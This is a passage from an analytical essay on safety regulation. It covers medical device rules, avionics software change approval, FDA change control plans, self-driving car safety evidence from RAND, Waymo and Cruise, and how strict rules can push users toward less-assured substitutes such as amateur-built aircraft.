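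Evidence that the regulation has reduced innovation is also thin. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of how the EU's rules affect new devices, notes that until recently that evidence consisted mostly of firms' own accounts. One newer study uses an economic model instead. A patent runs from the date of filing, so each month of assessment leaves the firm one month less to sell the device without competition. The model predicts that three extra years of protection for Class III devices would increase development aimed at the EU by about 13%. This figure estimates how firms would respond to longer protection, not how much development the regulation has already prevented. Longer protection would compensate firms for the delay but wouldn't get devices to patients any sooner.

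*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a study of medical software, reports that a lack of knowledge can also keep start-ups out of the market, and that acquiring the missing expertise raises their costs. This resembles the difficulty Stern found for small firms in the US.

The regulation demands more evidence for new devices and new assessments of old ones, and these demands probably have very different effects. Grennan and Town's results suggest that Europe needed more evidence on new stents than it used to require, because nobody yet knew how well they would perform. Reassessing a catheter that surgeons have used for 30 years also takes time and money but is likely to reveal much less. The net effect of a review depends heavily on how well people already understand the product's failures. It also depends on the kind of failure. Poly Implant Prothèse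 had a certificate for implants made with approved silicone and then used something else. A longer trial before sale would not have caught this, but a surprise inspection might have.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that moves some way towards this distinction. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead review devices periodically according to their risk. Breakthrough devices and those for rare conditions would get an easier route to market. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the changes before they become law.

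## The cost of changing a system after approval

Under Europe's recertification rules, manufacturers pay again to certify devices that have not changed. A new review is better justified when a product has changed, because the evidence behind an approval describes only one version.

In avionics, changing one line of code after approval produces a different program, which nobody has tested. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), a program's approved design includes its requirements, source code, the compiled code that runs on the aircraft and an index that identifies the exact configuration. Before official flight tests, inspectors check that the approved version is the one on the aircraft.

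The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) warns that a small local change can affect the whole system, so a manufacturer has to revalidate the software after any change. The agency examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those, or 79%, a change made after the software's first release had introduced the defect. These figures are old, and they don't give the risk of a typical change, because changes that went well never led to a recall. But they do show that updates can make a product worse.

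### What a small change to avionics software triggers

Suppose engineers want the thrust reverser program to recognise a landing sooner on a wet runway, so they adjust the filter that smooths the wheel-speed signal. They first carry out a change impact analysis, which the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes as working out how far the change reaches and what verification it requires. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends covering the version the engineers started from, the problems they mean to fix, and any effect on the software level, tools, processor, configuration data and interfaces. The analysis should also cover requirements and code that the change affects but the engineers did not edit, including the brake software if the brakes use the same wheel-speed signal.

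The engineers then do the verification that the analysis calls for. They review the new requirement, test the filter and repeat the tests of every function that depends on it. At level A they also measure test coverage of the new code, and someone other than the author checks the results. The engineers summarise the analysis for the authority. The amount of approval work that follows depends on the risk, and the Aerospace Industries Association (2022) lists classes of change from minor to substantial. Finally, airlines have to load the new version onto each aircraft.

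The FAA lets a developer modify an older program under the edition of DO-178 that applied when the program was first approved, but only if the developer can still use the original plans, processes and tools. Otherwise the developer must bring its processes up to DO-178C. A developer without a working copy of the original compiler may therefore have to update its processes to make even a small correction to a program from the 1990s.

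Much of this work costs about the same for one fix as for ten, so developers have a reason to save fixes up. Let each approval cost K, and let the improvements that a team finishes in a month be worth w for every month they are in use. If the team releases every B months, a finished improvement waits B/2 months on average, and the total monthly cost is

K/B + w × B/2,

which is lowest when B = √(2K/w). With K at $600,000 and w at $12,000, the best interval is ten months. Cutting the cost of approval by three-quarters, to $150,000, only halves the interval to five months.

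### Known faults that stay in service

Aviation authorities can approve a system that still has known faults. In *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), the FAA asks developers to classify and report each unresolved problem. A fault that could lead to a major failure or worse can remain only if a mitigation or justification makes its effect on safety acceptable.

Faults that emerge later can also remain for years. *Boeing 787 Power Issue to Receive Software Fix* (Aviation Today, 2015) reports that Boeing ran the 787's electrical system continuously for eight months in a laboratory and found that a software counter overflowed after 248 days. (A common type of 32-bit counter lasts about that long if it counts hundredths of a second.) All the generator control units would then go into a safe mode together, and the aircraft would lose its AC power. In May 2015 the FAA ordered airlines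 to switch the power off at least every 120 days. An airline that missed one restart could still do the next at 240 days, eight days before the overflow.

Boeing issued instructions for installing corrected software that December. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the agency proposed requiring the correction in August 2017, and the final rule took effect in November 2018, giving airlines 12 months to comply. An airline could therefore legally fly with the fault for about four and a half years after the first order. Installing the correction took five hours of work and cost $425 per aircraft, although some aircraft first needed other updates that took up to 16 more hours.

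Renewed approval does not explain most of this delay. Airlines could install the correction from December 2015, and the FAA had little reason to hurry them when an $85 restart removed nearly all the risk. But restarts work only if people remember them, and the FAA soon ordered more for a second fault. AVweb's *Dreamliner Reset AD Issued* (2016) describes this fault, which could reset all three flight control modules at once after 21 days of continuous power. The 2018 rule nearly tied airlines to one version of the software. Boeing pointed out that they might need special permission to install anything newer, and the FAA changed the wording to accept later approved versions.

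After an incident on a JetBlue A320 flight in October 2025, investigators traced a weakness in a flight control computer to a software update (EASA, 2026). Intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data. Airbus recalled around 6,000 A320s (ch-aviation, 2025), and EASA issued an emergency directive four weeks after the incident. The main remedy was to return to the previous software version, which took about three hours per aircraft (AeroMorning). Certification had not caught the weakness, but airlines could act quickly because the earlier version was already approved.

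### Approving updates in advance

The FDA's traditional approach also suits products that rarely change. The agency evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission when the manufacturer needs to change it, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Developers of AI devices expect to improve them repeatedly, so in 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes future updates in the plan, the agency reviews them along with the original device, and the manufacturer can then release them without a new submission. The FDA published final recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued them in August 2025.

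*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* summarises the three main parts of a plan: a list of the modifications the manufacturer may make, a protocol for developing and testing them with pass marks fixed in advance, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how its maker, IMVARIA, produced a second version under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the first. The new version also considers a patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses the old version when those data are missing. It had to meet the original targets of detecting more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 80% of those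 without it. IMVARIA also had to show that the new version was not 10 or more percentage points worse than the first on either measure.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

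Differences this small could be due to chance, so the study does not show that the update is an improvement. The update passed because it was very unlikely to be much worse than the originally authorised version. The 10-point margin is generous, so if each update were compared only with its predecessor, several could each lose a few points and pass while the device became much worse. Comparing with the original version, as this study did, prevents that. Testing many updates on the same 300 patients would create another problem, because one might eventually pass by luck.

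The plan covers only the modifications it specifies, and the manufacturer must carry them out as authorised, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025). Other changes can still require a new submission. For example, IMVARIA would have to submit to the FDA again if it wanted Fibresolve to diagnose lung cancer. The manufacturer also can't release an update under the plan if the update fails its preset tests.

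Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA authorised no plans before the third quarter of 2023, so those 43 are about 3% of the 1,357 AI devices it had authorised by early December 2025 (HealthDay, *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices*, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The two studies probably used different lists of devices and different ways of identifying plans.

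Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One may be that a manufacturer has to design convincing tests for software it has not yet written. Some manufacturers may also have no significant updates in mind, so a plan would be wasted work. Public information about the plans is also incomplete. Only 72% of the published descriptions covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of modifications, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

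### A safety case for every version

Developers of self-driving cars update their software much more often than aircraft manufacturers do, and US law does not require them to wait for approval. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February, would still let them update without approval but would require more evidence. The transport secretary would have to issue a rule by 30 September 2027 requiring a safety case for each version of an automated driving system. The manufacturer would complete the safety case itself and give it to the regulator on request. The bill was still in committee on 29 April, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*.

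The bill does not define "version", although much of its cost depends on that word. If every release counts, a developer that updates its cars every six weeks needs almost nine safety cases a year. Each could mostly repeat the last, but the developer would still have to check which arguments the new software affected, and that work might discourage small repairs. If only major releases count, a developer could change the driving software considerably without revisiting its safety case. A better test would be whether a change affects any claim or evidence in the existing safety case, which is close to the test already used in an avionics change impact analysis.

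### How approval time ages the software in use

Suppose that a developer finishes an improved version every B months and that renewed approval always takes A months. If the authority can review several versions at once, each one enters service A months after its completion and stays until the next replaces it B months later. Its average age while in use is

A + B/2.

If the authority reviews only one version at a time, and A is at least as long as B, the developer submits its newest version whenever a review ends. Each approved version then stays in use for A months instead of B, and its average age is

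A + A/2 = 1.5 × A.

The table assumes that the developer finishes a version every three months.

| Approval time | Average age, overlapping reviews | Average age, one review at a time | Newer versions waiting, one review at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 0 |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1 |
| 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months | 2.5 |
| 12 months | 13.5 months | 18 months | 5.5 |

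A year-long approval process does little harm if the developer improves its product once a decade. If the developer releases a new version every three months, users are four versions behind even when reviews overlap. If each version causes 10% fewer failures than the one before, those users have about 52% more failures than with the newest version (1/0.9⁴ ≈ 1.52). If only one version can be under review at a time, users fall further behind and the excess averages about 80%.

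### When slow change is safer

These sums assume that every version is better than the last, which the FDA's recall figures and the A320 update contradict. Suppose the newest version would normally cause 100 harms a year, and the version in use under a 12-month approval causes 152. Suppose also that, without approval, one update a year introduces a fault that triples the rate of harm, adding about 17 harms a month until the developer removes it. If the review would have caught the fault, fast updating is safer only if the developer removes it within about three months.

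How often a system should be updated depends on how quickly faults in an update can be detected. If a new version of self-driving software brakes too late at junctions, a developer with thousands of cars on the road will soon notice and can restore the old version. Detecting a one-in-a-billion fault in the same software may take decades of driving. Where the worst failures are rare and catastrophic, as in flight controls, there is a much stronger case for keeping software that has already flown millions of hours.

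Security holes need fast fixes because attackers can exploit them as soon as they are known. Operators can prevent a predictable counter overflow by restarting the system every 120 days, but they can't predict when an attacker will strike. Aviation's procedures were not designed with such attacks in mind. In 2022 the Aerospace Industries Association found that the guidance on analysing security changes did not fit the established processes for other software and system changes.

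Approval in advance can give users faster updates while keeping review in place, if the developer can describe the range of changes beforehand and test whether each update stays within it. Fibresolve met both conditions because its maker knew which inputs it wanted to add and could compare the two versions on patients with confirmed diagnoses. A developer of a general-purpose AI model could write a similar plan for a narrow change, such as a new filter for dangerous requests. It would struggle to write one for its next model, because it can't list in advance everything that model will be able to do, let alone write a test for each new ability.

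## Self-driving cars: the cost of waiting for more safety

A self-driving car has a much narrower job than a general-purpose AI model, and its performance can be compared with that of human drivers. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority has to approve a driving system before it carries passengers. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how a computer drives. In the list of planned rules published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA acknowledges that there is no uniform way to assess these systems and that developers face a patchwork of state laws.

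American experience with self-driving cars therefore provides little evidence of what a worst-case rule would cost. It is mostly experience with a weaker requirement, that the cars crash less often than human drivers do, and with safety cases that developers write voluntarily.

The best-known standard for such safety cases is UL 4600, which the US standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It lists hazards and questions that a developer's argument should address and calls for an independent check of the argument. But it sets no maximum crash rate, and no federal law requires developers to follow it.

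Waymo has developed its own safety case, in which it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and checks each new combination of software and hardware against them before release. The goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk", and Waymo says that a lower crash rate than the average driver's doesn't establish this. Some of its tests use a tougher benchmark, an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger.

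Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in 2027, the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. The safety principles behind that decision must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UN body that writes vehicle regulations has drawn up rules for automated driving that set a similar benchmark and require a safety case and an audit of how the developer manages safety. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, an authority would check all of this first.

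A careful driver is harder to match than an average one. Brooks (2026), who heads the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, told Congress that impairment is a factor in a third of fatal crashes. If impaired drivers cover only a small share of all miles, unimpaired drivers have roughly a third fewer fatal crashes per mile than average. A car that was 10% safer than the average driver would then fail the British test.

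### RAND's forecast

Should a regulator allow that car anyway? *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. At its simplest, the calculation for each year is

lives saved = deaths without self-driving cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are.

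*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) also lets the user vary how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, whether self-driving cars lead people to travel more, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then trust them more, so the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

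Kalra and Groves ran 500 such futures. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives. At best it saved about as many, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The futures are combinations of assumptions with no probabilities attached, so this unanimous result doesn't make the conclusion certain. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless car project, but said this did not influence the study.

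A cruder version of the model helps show where the result comes from. In this version, road deaths would stay constant without self-driving cars. The cars' safety rises linearly to 90% and their share of miles rises linearly to 80%, and both then stay level. The table gives the deaths prevented by 2070, in years' worth of US road deaths.

| Launch | Deaths prevented by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% in 2035 | 21.0 years' worth |
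| 2040 at 90% safer | 10.8 |
| 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% only in 2040 | 20.5 |
| 2020 at 10% safer, with no improvement | 2.4 |
| 2040 at 90% safer, with 80% of miles from the first day | 21.6 |

The first two rows are in nearly the same proportion as RAND's own totals. RAND stresses that cars learn faster when more of them are on the road, and the third row removes that advantage by making the cars 90% safer in 2040 regardless of how many are in use. The early launch still prevents almost twice as many deaths as the late one, because people replace their cars slowly and a 20-year head start matters more than faster learning. In the last row, even an instant switch in 2040 would barely make up for the wait.

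The benefit of launching early depends on the cars getting better after release. If they stayed at 10% safer, waiting would prevent more than four times as many deaths. A regulator who allowed early release but then made software updates slow and expensive could therefore lose most of the benefit.

### Cruise and the risk of a backlash

RAND's model leaves out the possibility that an early disaster stops the technology altogether. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. Kalra concluded that the right time to launch was probably between the two extremes.

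Suppose a disaster soon after an early launch ended self-driving cars for good, and a late launch carried no such risk. In the crude model, the early launch would still prevent more deaths on average unless the chance of the disaster was above about 49% (1 − 10.8/21.0). If the disaster halted self-driving cars only temporarily, that threshold would be higher.

The nearest thing to a real test came in 2023, when Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was quickly expanding its robotaxi service in San Francisco and other cities. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is usually a sensible safety manoeuvre after a collision, but here it injured her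 further.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Officials said Cruise had not initially shown them video of the dragging, but the company disputed this. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

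The backlash ended Cruise's service but not the industry. Waymo kept operating in the same city and went on to grow much faster. Cruise might have survived too if it had been open about the crash, so the case is better evidence of how regulators react to a company they don't trust than of how the public reacts to accidents. It is also only one case, and a crash that killed several people might have had wider effects. Nobody outside the company knows whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, because the company did not have to publish how far they had driven.

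### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo does publish its mileage. Through June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They are Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they drive without human supervision within set limits. The main independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years.

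| | Waymo's figures | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Police-reportable crashes | Not among the main results | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer (841 fewer) | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer (55 fewer) | No figure |

The two sources give similar figures for injury crashes, although their methods differ. Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the comparison would still show about 74% fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars.

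The IIHS researchers instead read the companies' crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars, where human drivers would have had about 200. Their judgement could be wrong, but even if the true number were 50% higher, Waymo would still have had about 52% fewer such crashes than human drivers.

Results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates that were 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from a small sample because Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024. Waymo's own, later data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin and 90% fewer in San Francisco. One likely reason for the difference is that the IIHS figures also include crashes that only damaged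 property.

The large reduction in serious-injury crashes rests on very few events. Waymo's cars had three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Because three is such a small number, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's count could also rise, because the company lists a crash's severity as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

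A better robot driver can prevent only some of the crashes that involve other people's mistakes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison with human drivers on deaths. At the US average of roughly one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three over the same distance. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are some evidence that the cars would prevent many deaths, but they are not independent, because Waymo's engineers built both the software and the test.

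The results also apply only to the places where the cars drive. Waymo operates in selected areas of a few cities with hardly any snow, and its comparison leaves out freeways. Claims Journal reports that Waymo suspended freeway service after the construction-zone incidents that led to its recall, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. In Texas, a Waymo car drove into flood water in April 2026 and another recall followed, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

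Some failures don't appear in crash rates. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes Fourth of July traffic jams and malfunctions during a power cut. NHTSA has told developers to keep their cars out of the way of emergency crews. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may harm a patient without crashing. A power cut can affect hundreds of robotaxis at once, whereas human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent.

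Even with these limits, Waymo's record is much better than RAND's early-launch policy required. It also undermines RAND's assumption that cars could not plausibly become far safer without widespread use. Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 50 million miles, which is about one sixty-thousandth of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Perhaps the cars learned enough from a small fleet, from simulation and from years of testing with a human at the wheel.

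### What a year's delay costs

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of what caution costs. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets, and Waymo's cars have about 0.01. Waymo says only that its cars drive millions of miles a week. Its total grew by an average of about 2.8 million a week in the 18 months to June 2026, so 4 million is a plausible round figure for a service that is still expanding. A year without that service would then mean

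(0.21 − 0.01) × 4 × 52 ≈ 42

more serious crashes, and about 645 more with any injury.

The result varies a lot by city. If all those miles were in San Francisco, where the human rate is 0.39, a year's delay would mean about 77 more serious crashes. In Phoenix it would mean about 19. The calculation also assumes that each Waymo mile replaces a mile of human driving. But robotaxis drive some miles empty, and some of their passengers would have taken a bus. If it took 1.5 Waymo miles to replace one mile of human driving, the estimate would fall to about 27 additional serious crashes.

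On the other hand, 42 could be far too low if the delay comes early in a service's growth. A developer that starts a year late stays a year behind, so by any later date it has lost the equivalent of its most recent year of operation, when the fleet would have been largest. If Waymo's service eventually grows tenfold with the same safety advantage, starting a year later would have meant about 420 more serious crashes in total.

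Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and didn't open its driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. A less cautious company might have moved faster, and its cars could have avoided some of the crashes that injured people in the meantime.

But the estimate uses the safety record of cars that had already been through those years of testing. An earlier version might have crashed as often as people do, in which case releasing it would have prevented no crashes. Releasing it could also have led to an accident like Cruise's. Caution was not the only cause of delay, since Waymo also had to make the technology work and pay for expensive vehicles and sensors.

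Waiting did little direct harm at first. Over the roughly 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove by themselves from 2021 to 2024, they had only about 10 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Two companies are too few to prove that caution led to the better outcome, but the evidence is consistent with caution being worthwhile early on, when the fleet was small and nobody knew how safe the cars were.

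That reasoning no longer supports holding back the same cars on similar city streets. They have performed well over hundreds of millions of miles, and each month of delay there now means about three or four serious crashes that they would have prevented. The case is different for freeways and snow, where Waymo has little evidence, and the construction-zone recall suggests that its cars were not fully ready for freeways.

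### The rules Congress and NHTSA are writing

Congress has been trying to replace differing state laws on self-driving cars. The SELF DRIVE bill would require manufacturers to prepare the safety cases described earlier for each version of a driving system. In return, states could not ban the sale of a system that has a safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

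By mid-June 2026, the responsible House committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the bill, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The committee's leaders hoped to attach it to a large highway bill, for which Congress faced a 30 September deadline. Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026) describes the Senate's slow progress on the highway bill.

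Lawmakers had agreed more on self-driving trucks. In May another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a version of the highway bill that would give the transport department two years to write a safety standard for them. Manufacturers would have to use a safety case to show that a truck drives at least as safely as a human. The bill would still require a person on board trucks carrying hazardous materials and vehicles that mainly carry children, such as school buses. This would make the technology less useful where a crash could do the most harm, but would still let ordinary freight go driverless.

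The industry argues for national rules partly because complying with different state laws takes time and money, and partly because it says delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites RAND's study to explain why it doesn't wait until its cars are perfect. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, goes further and blames lawyers who earn money from crashes for keeping safer cars off the road.

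Brooks objected to a draft of the SELF DRIVE bill in January. He compared its safety cases, which manufacturers would hand over only on request, to a quiz that they "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He also objected that states would lose much of their power to act, even though no federal safety rules would exist yet, and feared that the draft would make it harder for injured people to sue. The last objection deserves some weight because Rogers's study of medical devices suggests that the threat of lawsuits can keep manufacturers careful when regulators check less.

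His objection to the safety cases resembles Rushby's worry that too few people review them. An independent assessor would make the safety case more credible without requiring government approval, but would need enough time and access to find real problems.

NHTSA is removing some requirements and planning others. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive. The change would help Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, according to *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026). Morrison, the agency's head, wants to remove the rule's design restrictions while keeping the same braking performance. Such a change can restore lost capability without weakening the safety requirement. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports that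 in October the agency proposed further equipment rules for these vehicles, including cyan lights.

The behaviour tests that Morrison announced in July are much further from becoming law. The agency classed the project as deregulatory and scheduled only a first request for public comment, in October 2026. A fixed set of tests could miss the unusual situations that Waymo's cars have handled badly. For example, a car could pass a test with a standard school bus and still fail to stop for one half hidden by a lorry.

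Better crash data would cost developers much less than a new approval process. IIHS notes that companies must report crashes but not how many driverless miles their cars travel, so researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage. They also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and read the remaining descriptions by hand, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow. If every developer had to report its driverless miles, regulators could at least find out which developers' cars are safer than human drivers.

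## When users turn to less-assured systems

The rules that Congress and NHTSA are writing for self-driving cars don't cover a car whose driver has to keep watching the road, even if software does all the steering and braking. Tesla alone has put such software in more than three million American cars.

Diversion usually depends on a gap like this, where a strict rule covers one category of product but not others that do a similar job. A pilot might rely on a tablet instead of a certified display, or a company might download an open-weight AI model because a more tightly controlled one refuses its requests. Other people keep using what they already have. That is also diversion if the new system would have been safer, but it is easy to overlook because it leaves no purchase record.

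### When a strict rule backfires

Let b be the harm per user without the rule, a the harm in the assured system, s the harm in the substitute, and d the share of users who move because of the rule. With the rule, the average harm is (1 − d) × a + d × s. The rule therefore reduces harm only if

d < (b − a) / (s − a).

If the harm per user is 10 without the rule, 5 in the assured system and 20 in the substitute, the rule reduces total harm only if fewer than a third of users (5/15) switch to the substitute. That limit falls quickly as the substitute gets more dangerous.

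| Harm in the substitute | Share of users at which the rule stops helping |
|---|---|
| 12 | 71% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 5% |

If the substitute is safer than what people would have used without the rule, users switching to it can shrink the rule's benefit but can't make the rule reduce safety overall.

People who would have chosen the substitute anyway don't count towards d. Suppose that 40% of users have the substitute, but half of them would have picked it without the rule. Average harm without the rule would have been 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. With the rule it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11. The rule helps, even though 40% looks like too many, because it moved only a quarter of the people who would otherwise have used the regulated product.

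A regulator can also draw people back to the assured system by relaxing its requirements. If an easier rule raises the harm in the assured system from 5 to 6 but cuts the share of people using the substitute from 40% to 20%, average harm falls from 11 to 8.8. The FAA has been trying a similar approach with small aircraft for about a decade.

### Small aircraft

A company that sells a small aeroplane in the US normally needs FAA certification for its design, and owners may install only approved equipment in it. Amateur-built aircraft are exempt from most of these requirements. If amateurs did more than half of the construction for their own education or recreation, the FAA classes the aircraft as experimental. Its owner must test-fly it for a set number of hours, but nobody has to show that the design or the instruments meet certification standards.

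The same instrument can therefore have two prices. In 2016 Garmin, an avionics maker, sold its small G5 flight display for about $1,200 to owners of experimental aircraft and about $2,150 to owners of certified ones, although the packages were not identical. An owner who didn't want to pay for certified electronics could keep old mechanical gyroscopes, some of which depend on an air pump that can fail while the plane is in cloud. Many pilots also carry a tablet that shows maps, terrain and nearby traffic. The tablet needs no approval because it isn't installed in the aircraft, and it can't legally replace the required instruments. A pilot who uses a tablet in addition to those instruments is probably safer than one without it, so using a less-assured system in this way may do more good than harm.

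According to Flying's *New FAA Policy Encourages the Use of Safety Equipment*, the certification process had made it very expensive to bring new equipment to market. The FAA first simplified approval for angle-of-attack indicators, which help pilots avoid stalling. It then issued *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016), a policy for equipment that no regulation requires but should measurably improve safety. The simplest route covers devices whose failure would have only minor effects. AVweb's *FAA Eases Safety Gear Approvals* lists traffic and terrain warnings, attitude indicators and autopilots among the candidates. Approval covers the device but not its installation, so an owner may still need separate approval for a major modification. The policy partly corrects for the fact that ordinary certification levels don't reflect how much good a function does.

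Whole aircraft are a more worrying case, because amateur-built ones crash more often. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied them in 2012, and *GA accident rate and experimental aircraft* (2021) reproduces some of its figures. Nearly 33,000 amateur-built aircraft made up almost 10% of the US general aviation fleet, which excludes airlines and the military, but they accounted for 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. The table adds rates from General Aviation News (2012), Plane & Pilot's *Amateur-Built Safety*, and a study by Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB, titled *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2*.

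| Where and when | All accidents, amateur-built against other aircraft | More serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2001–2011 | More than 2 times the rate | Fatal: more than 3 times |
| US, 2010 | 21.17 against 9.49 per 100,000 flight hours | Fatal: 5.27 per 100,000 hours for amateur-built aircraft |
| Australia, 1988–2010 | 3 times the rate | Fatal or serious injury: more than 5 times |

*Homebuilt Aircraft Safety 1998-2008*, an analysis in the builders' magazine Kitplanes, instead describes the rates as comparable to those of certified fleets. The two sides may disagree partly because they choose different certified aircraft for comparison and estimate flying hours differently.

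Suppose the NTSB is right that home-built aircraft have three times the fatal accident rate of factory-built ones. If a new certification rule cut the factory-built rate by a fifth, from 1.25 to 1 in relative terms, the home-built rate would stay at 3.75. The rule would then do net harm if it drove more than 0.25/2.75, or one in eleven, of factory-built owners to home-built aircraft. That threshold is low, but it assumes that the aircraft cause the whole difference in accident rates.

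Uncertified instruments may contribute very little to accidents in amateur-built aircraft. *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a summary by the NTSB, reports that engine failure and loss of control were by far the most common problems. Accidents clustered early in an aircraft's life and soon after a sale. Of the 224 accidents the board studied from 2011, 14 happened on a new owner's first flight. The ATSB similarly found that the pilots in amateur-built accidents had more experience overall than other accident pilots but less in the type they were flying. The NTSB recommended better flight testing, documents and training, all of which cost much less than certifying every design.

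Nobody knows how many amateur builders would have bought factory-built aircraft if certification weren't required. A new factory-built four-seater costs several hundred thousand dollars, partly because of certification but also because of small production runs and lawsuits. And many people build aircraft because they enjoy it, and would do so whatever the rules for factories were.

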